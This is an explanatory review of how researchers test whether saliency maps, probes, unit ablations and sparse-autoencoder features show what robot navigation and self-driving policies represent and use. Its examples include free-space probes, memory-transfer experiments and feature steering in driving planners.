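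Makowski and colleagues suggest that the models also respond to irrelevant cues, perhaps because of accidental patterns in the training data. They also treat ISS's higher scores as a reason to prefer it to Integrated Gradients. But the same scores can't show both that a model relies on irrelevant cues and that one method's maps are more accurate. If a model relies on an irrelevant picture frame, an accurate map will highlight the frame and score badly against the human marks.

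A change in the robot's next few steps also doesn't necessarily affect whether it arrives. Makowski and colleagues blurred a growing share of the earlier images in the models' memory and let the robots complete their routes.

| Model | Success, memory intact | Success, 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56% | 36% |
| DualVLN | 49% | 22% |
| AwareVLN | 58% | 16% |
| NaVILA | 50% | 14% |

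CorrectNav's predicted steps were quite sensitive to the blurring, but its success rate fell the least. The four models' sensitivities are hard to compare because the models predict different numbers of steps at a time, though AwareVLN and NaVILA are more alike in this respect. AwareVLN's steps were less sensitive than NaVILA's, but its success rate fell by 43 percentage points, compared with 36 for NaVILA. The percentages are consistent with 134 runs per setting, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference. Still, there is no sign that the less sensitive model was more robust.

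The two measurements can disagree because ISS tests each decision from a fixed point on the correct route. During a real run, a robot can correct a wrong turn at the next step, or a small error can take it somewhere it can't recover from.

### Sensible maps from fragile policies

The comparison of policies with and without memory of earlier observations in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* suggests that a policy may not cope with a new background even if its map covers the things a person would look at. In one of the simulated tasks, two robot arms pick up a hammer, hand it over and put it in a bin. The policy without memory produced the most human-like maps on this task. The table gives its success rate and those of two policies with memory. Training for all three partly replaced the less salient parts of the images with other pictures.

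| Policy | Original background | Changed background |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The policy without memory was the weakest even on the original background, so its low score on the changed background partly reflects a general lack of skill. But it kept only about a tenth of its success when the background changed, while the diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, kept about two thirds. The comparison of maps uses three selected examples from this one task. They show that a sensible map doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that such maps indicate poor robustness.

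A policy with memory may not need to attend to the hammer in every frame, so its map can seem odd to a person who sees only the current image. The maps are also computed from the image encoder's output, not from the robot's movement, so they show which pixels affect the features but not how the rest of the policy uses those features.

A map traced back from the robot's movement would still show only where the policy is sensitive in the images used to make it. Each cell in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a new tablecloth can change the values at the gripper while the highlight stays on the gripper. Testing robustness to backgrounds therefore requires changing the background and running the robot.

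### Choosing how to change the image

Every way of editing an image introduces its own errors, which can make a region look more or less important than it is.

| Edit | Used by | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Greydanus and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Makowski and colleagues | Leaves plain surfaces unchanged and borders in place, so it can miss real dependence |
| Masking | Zeiler and Fergus, Kim and Canny, Do and colleagues | Adds a new shape with sharp edges, which can change the action by itself |
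| Moving | Bojarski and colleagues | Leaves gaps, breaks lines and covers neighbouring objects |
| Realistic editing | Beylier and colleagues, in simple games | Can change several things at once or leave traces that people don't notice |

Duplicate cues can hide a region's importance in all four cases. The best protection against errors introduced by one edit is to repeat the test with a different edit. If blurring, masking and moving the same kerb all change the steering, but the same edits to an equally sharp edge elsewhere do not, such errors are unlikely to explain the result.

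Realistic editing is the most informative method when it works, because the policy receives an image that could occur. In a simulator, an engineer can remove a chair and its shadow and leave everything else unchanged, but in a photograph, software has to invent the floor behind the chair. The edited photograph may contain distortions that people can't see but that affect the policy, as happened when networks used invisible distortions in some of the images from NVIDIA's simulator for steering. To check for this, an engineer can have the software remove the chair and then paint the same chair back. If the steering still differs from the steering for the original photograph, the policy is reacting to the editing.

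A physical change to the scene needs no image-editing software, and it could settle whether a robot such as Intention-Net's uses the line between wall and floor. The level camera from the earlier example is half a metre above the floor and has a focal length of 160 pixels, so the foot of a wall 1 metre away appears 80 pixels below the horizon. Painting the lowest 25 centimetres of the wall the colour of the floor would raise the visible border to 40 pixels below the horizon, where the foot of a wall 2 metres away would normally appear. A policy that judges distance by this line should then slow down or turn later. Painting a strip of the same size higher on the wall would be the control. Gao and colleagues' paper reports no test of this kind, so their pictures don't show whether the wall lines affect the robot's driving.

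## Does a highlight on the floor mean that the policy represents free space?

A highlight on the floor shows only that an activation map overlaps the floor. It could come from a channel that responds to shiny tiles and stays just as bright when a box blocks the way. The claim that the policy represents free space is stronger, because it means that the policy's activity contains information about where the robot can drive. An even stronger claim is that the policy uses this information to choose its speed and steering. Gao and colleagues' single example of free space in Intention-Net's highest layer is evidence only of overlap.

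| Claim | Test | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The map overlaps the floor | Score the map against labelled pixels in many frames | A fixed patch at the bottom of the image |
| The activity contains information about free space | Train a probe to predict free space in new places | The same kind of probe on an untrained network |
| The policy uses the information | Change the activity and record the action | An equally large change to other activity |

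### Scoring the overlap

Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection, which keeps only the regions where a channel responds most strongly, also turns overlap into a number. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, describe the score, which compares those regions with the pixels that people have labelled as a given concept, such as floor. For channel $k$ and concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU),

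$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of highlighted pixels in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set of labelled ones. The sums run over many images, so one lucky frame has little effect.

Suppose a frame has 400 pixels, of which 200 are floor. A channel highlights 100 pixels, and 80 of them are on the floor. Together, the highlight and the floor cover 100 + 200 − 80 = 220 pixels, so the score is 80/220 ≈ 0.36.

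A robot's camera nearly always has floor at the bottom of its view. A strip of 100 pixels along the bottom edge, of which 90 are floor, scores 90/210 = 0.43. A strip that fills the bottom half of the frame, with 160 of its 200 pixels on the floor, scores 160/240 = 0.67. Both strips score higher than the channel, even though they are the same in every image.

Zhou and colleagues use a fixed cut-off instead of such a baseline, counting a channel as a detector if it scores above 0.04. The cut-off is low because their threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of pixels over the whole image set. With these settings, no channel can qualify as a floor detector in a set of corridor images. If floor fills 30% of the pixels, even a channel that highlights only floor scores at most 0.5/30, or about 0.017. Anyone who applies the method to a navigation policy therefore has to choose a threshold that keeps more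 pixels, and then needs the fixed strip for comparison.

This test is most useful on frames where the floor has an unusual shape because a wall is close or a box stands in the way. A channel that follows the floor should change in these frames, while the strip stays where it is. The labels should also mark free space instead of floor, because a 40-centimetre gap between two chairs is floor, but a robot 50 centimetres wide can't drive through it.

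A channel's label can also become inaccurate when the network is retrained. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on photographs of objects and retrained it on photographs of scenes, and a channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Some of the channels that changed kept responding to similar colours or textures. A "floor" channel could likewise turn out to respond to smooth grey surfaces, and a label from an image classifier may not hold after the classifier is retrained for navigation.

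### Reading free space from a learned map

To test whether a policy's activations contain information about free space, researchers freeze the policy, record its activations on camera images from many places, and train a probe to predict free space from them. They then test the probe on images from places left out of its training.

Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017) did this with a two-part policy in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*. A convolutional network, the mapper, turns camera images into a grid of numbers laid out like a floor plan around the robot, and the policy shifts this grid as the robot moves. A planner then uses the grid and the goal to choose the next move. The policy learned by imitating shortest paths through simulations of real buildings, and the mapper received no labels showing which places were free.

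Simple readouts trained on the grid nevertheless predicted free space. In the published examples, the predictions match the true floor plan around places the robot has visited and are generally better at finer scales. In two examples, the robot looks through a doorway and the readout predicts free space that the camera can't see. Other readouts distinguished hallway floors from room floors.

Gupta and colleagues show these results only as pictures, without a score or a readout from an untrained mapper for comparison. The mapper's image network was already trained on ImageNet, so general image features might have been enough to produce them. The readout may also have contributed some of the knowledge, because its own training could have taught it that rooms lie behind doorways.

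The paper's free-space scores come from a separate experiment, in which the team trained the mapper directly to predict free space. The mapper reached an average precision of 74.9 out of 100 from colour images, compared with 56.1 for projecting measured depths onto the floor plan. This shows that the design can learn free space from explicit labels, but it doesn't show that the mapper learns free space when it is trained for navigation.

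A more relevant comparison used depth images as input. The policy reached its goal within 39 steps in 79.5% of runs with the learned mapper, and in 62.9% when the projected depths replaced the mapper. The learned grid therefore contains something useful that the projection lacks. This might be a guess about unseen free space or something else, such as whether the robot is in a hallway.

### Reachable positions in an agent's memory

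*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) provides scores and untrained controls. Its system, iSEE, examines simulated robots ("agents") whose convolutional image network feeds a recurrent memory of 512 units. Some agents had to find an object, such as a bowl. Others had to reach a point, and a sensor gave them its distance and direction.

The probes predicted whether the agent could reach each of 36 surrounding positions, at three distances in each of 12 directions. Good agents rarely bump into things, so their own routes contain few collisions to learn from. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person steer through the rooms, deliberately colliding with things and revisiting places, and made every agent follow the same routes. This gave about 28,000 moments for training the probes and 20,000 in other rooms for testing them.

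For the better object-finding agent, the probe's predictions for the nearest position straight ahead had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. The area under the ROC curve was 0.75, so the probe ranked a reachable position above a blocked one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Positions behind the agent were harder to predict. The same agent with an untrained memory did clearly worse, so navigation training had changed what the memory retained. But the image network was a frozen ResNet-18, so this result doesn't show that convolutional layers learn free space from navigation.

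For the point-reaching agents, by contrast, probes could predict reachable positions even when the agents were untrained. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time. With the image blanked out, positions behind the agent were the easiest to predict. They suggest this is because a change in the distance to the target reveals that the agent has just come from there. With the distance sensor replaced by noise, positions ahead were easier to predict, but probes did no better on the trained ResNet agent than on its untrained version. Training improved predictions for the position straight ahead only in an agent with a small five-layer convolutional network, which had been trained along with the rest of the policy.

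Without those controls, the point-reaching agents would have looked like clear evidence that navigation training teaches free space.

### Maps in agents without vision

A policy can also hold information about free space without seeing a floor. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sense only their own movement and know where the goal is relative to the start. In unfamiliar houses taken from 3D scans of real buildings, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, mostly by following walls.

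After each run, a separate network, the decoder, used the agent's final memory to predict the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The houses were new to both networks. The average IoU between predicted and true free space was 32.5%. As a control, the team moved an agent with random weights along the same kind of path and trained a second decoder on its memory. That decoder scored 12.5%, so navigation training had made free space much easier to recover from the memory. As with Gupta and colleagues' readout, some of the information in the predicted plans came from the decoder. Because houses have corridors, it often drew a second, parallel wall when the agent had walked beside one.

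Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory helped navigation. They copied one agent's final memory into a second agent, which then had to travel between the same two points. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. In a fairer comparison, it scored about 13 percentage points higher than second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained agent. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas that the first had never entered.

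This is better evidence than a decoded map because the copied memory changed what an agent did. But the second agent had trained to use such memories, so although the experiment shows that the information is usable, it doesn't show that the first agent used it the same way.

The result did not clearly extend to agents that can see. For agents with a depth camera and a ResNet-50, the decoded maps scored slightly lower with training (40.1%) than without it (42.9%), but their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on free and blocked cells, was higher with training (61.8% versus 53.1%).

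The fixed strip suggests how this could happen. If 40% of the cells are free, a decoder that labels every cell free has an IoU of 40% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level. The untrained agent's scores are similar, so its higher IoU may mean little. Wijmans and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that an agent with good vision has less need to build a map because it can see the details when it needs them.

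### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can find information that the policy ignores. Intention-Net's DLM version makes this easy to see, because its steering angle depends on the camera through a weighted sum of channel averages, $\sum_k w_{g,k}F_k$, where $g$ is the current instruction. Suppose a linear probe predicts free space from the same averages as $\sum_k v_k F_k$. Pushing the averages a distance $\delta$ in the probe's direction, so that each $F_k$ becomes $F_k + \delta v_k$, changes the steering by

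$$\Delta\theta_g = \delta \sum_k w_{g,k}\,v_k.$$

With two channels, a probe with weights (0, 1) might predict free space perfectly. If the steering weights are (2, 0), pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the steering.

This zero wouldn't prove that the policy ignores free space either. The first channel might also follow free space, and the policy might steer by it. A probe finds one way to read the information, and the policy may have learned another.

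Models that answer questions about driving scenes can encode information without using it correctly. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made simulated street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Linear probes could often tell the scenes apart from a model's internal activity even when the model answered the question wrongly. In other cases, such as the direction an object faces, a linear probe could not find the information. These models produce text instead of steering, but finding information in a navigation policy with a probe likewise doesn't show that the policy uses it.

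### Switching off neurons

Dwivedi and colleagues tested whether the agents used the information that a probe decoded from their memory. They ranked the memory units by how much each contributed to the probe's prediction, then fixed the highest-ranked ones at their average activity. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units.

In the object-finding agent, removing just 10 of the units that signal the target greatly reduced path efficiency. Removing the units for reachable positions reduced it less, while removing as many as 50 random units had no significant effect. The agent therefore seems to use the reachability units. But its success rate rose without them, which is odd if it uses them to avoid obstacles. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more after they were removed.

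Removing 50 reachability units had almost no effect on the point-reaching agent with the small convolutional network. Training had improved the prediction straight ahead in this agent, so its memory contained information about free space, but there was no sign that the agent used it. Other units may have held the same information, in which case removing 50 of the 512 would not be enough to show whether the agent used it.

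The same experiment shows how a unit's label can mislead. Removing 50 units that the probe used to predict the distance from the start brought the success rate almost to zero. But six of those units were also among the top 50 for the distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop, so the first result doesn't show that the agent needs to know how far it has come. The highest-ranked unit for distance from the start also hardly varied.

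### Sparse features in a driving planner

Single units are often hard to label because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns. If two of its patterns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), it can write the activity (3, 1, 4) as three times the first plus the second. In general,

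$$x \approx Dz,$$

where $x$ is the activity, each column of $D$ is one pattern, and $z$ says how strongly each pattern is present. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while allowing only a few nonzero values in $z$. These values are the features, and an engineer can change one of them, rebuild $x$ and let the rest of the network run.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare what a feature responds to with what it does. The planner receives a front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder splits the 384 numbers just before this step into 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

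First, they used image-editing software to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how each feature changed. Then they amplified each feature directly, in the scenes where it was most active, and recorded the change in braking. If a feature signals "stop", it should rise after such an edit, and amplifying it should make the car brake.

The two measurements agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. This alignment is too weak to predict what any one feature does, though Gagvani and colleagues describe it as consistently positive. Some of the mismatch may come from the editing software, which in one failed example added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

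Naming a feature after the scenes where it is most active can give the wrong idea of what it does. Feature 137 had the strongest reliable effect on braking, and amplifying it made the car brake harder. Yet it belongs to a group of features that are most active when the car drives fast and straight, which may simply be because a fast car has more speed to lose. Someone who looked only at its typical scenes might call it "open road".

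Many features may not describe the view at all. When Gagvani and colleagues combined the same images with different instructions and recent motions, about two thirds of the variation in the features came from the instruction and the motion alone.

### The limits of naming features

Motzkus and Bernhard (*Driving the Wrong Way*, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two other driving planners and concluded that a complete dictionary of named features is generally not feasible. They looked at the scenes that activate each feature most, grouped features that are active together, and traced features back to the camera image as heat maps. They warn that the heat maps can be misleading because a feature may represent the lighting, the layout of the whole scene or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image. In one planner, the convolutional layers also tended to produce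 strong highlights in the centre of the image, which could hide the real signal.

A feature's activity and its influence on the planner also differed here. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight path the planner chose. Features for a car ahead influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at them.

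Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that their analysis had linked to poor decisions. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area, the metric here closest to free space, rose from 0.746 to 0.875.

Switching off the three features clearly affects the planner's choices, but this doesn't show that they represent drivable area. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the features for their influence on the scores, without establishing what the features represent, and they report no run with three other features switched off.

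### What remains open for indoor policies

There is fair evidence that some indoor policies with convolutional image networks carry information about free space. Most of this evidence comes from the memory or learned map that follows the convolutional layers, and comparisons with untrained controls don't always support a role for navigation training. There is even less evidence that the policies use this information. Removing reachability units made one agent's paths less efficient but barely changed another's behaviour. Two teams changed internal features of driving planners and measured the result, but both worked with features close to the output and tested them on recorded scenes.

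Gao and colleagues report no overlap score, probe or internal intervention for Intention-Net. A direct test would start with pairs of corridor images in which the same object stands either in the robot's path or beside it. Averaging the difference in each channel's activity between the paired images over many objects, such as boxes, chairs and bags, would give a pattern for a blocked path that depends little on what any one object looks like. Adding this pattern to the activity for a clear corridor should make the robot slow down or turn, and a random pattern of the same size should have much less effect. If the robot drove on as before, its policy would not be using that pattern, even if the heat map covered the floor.
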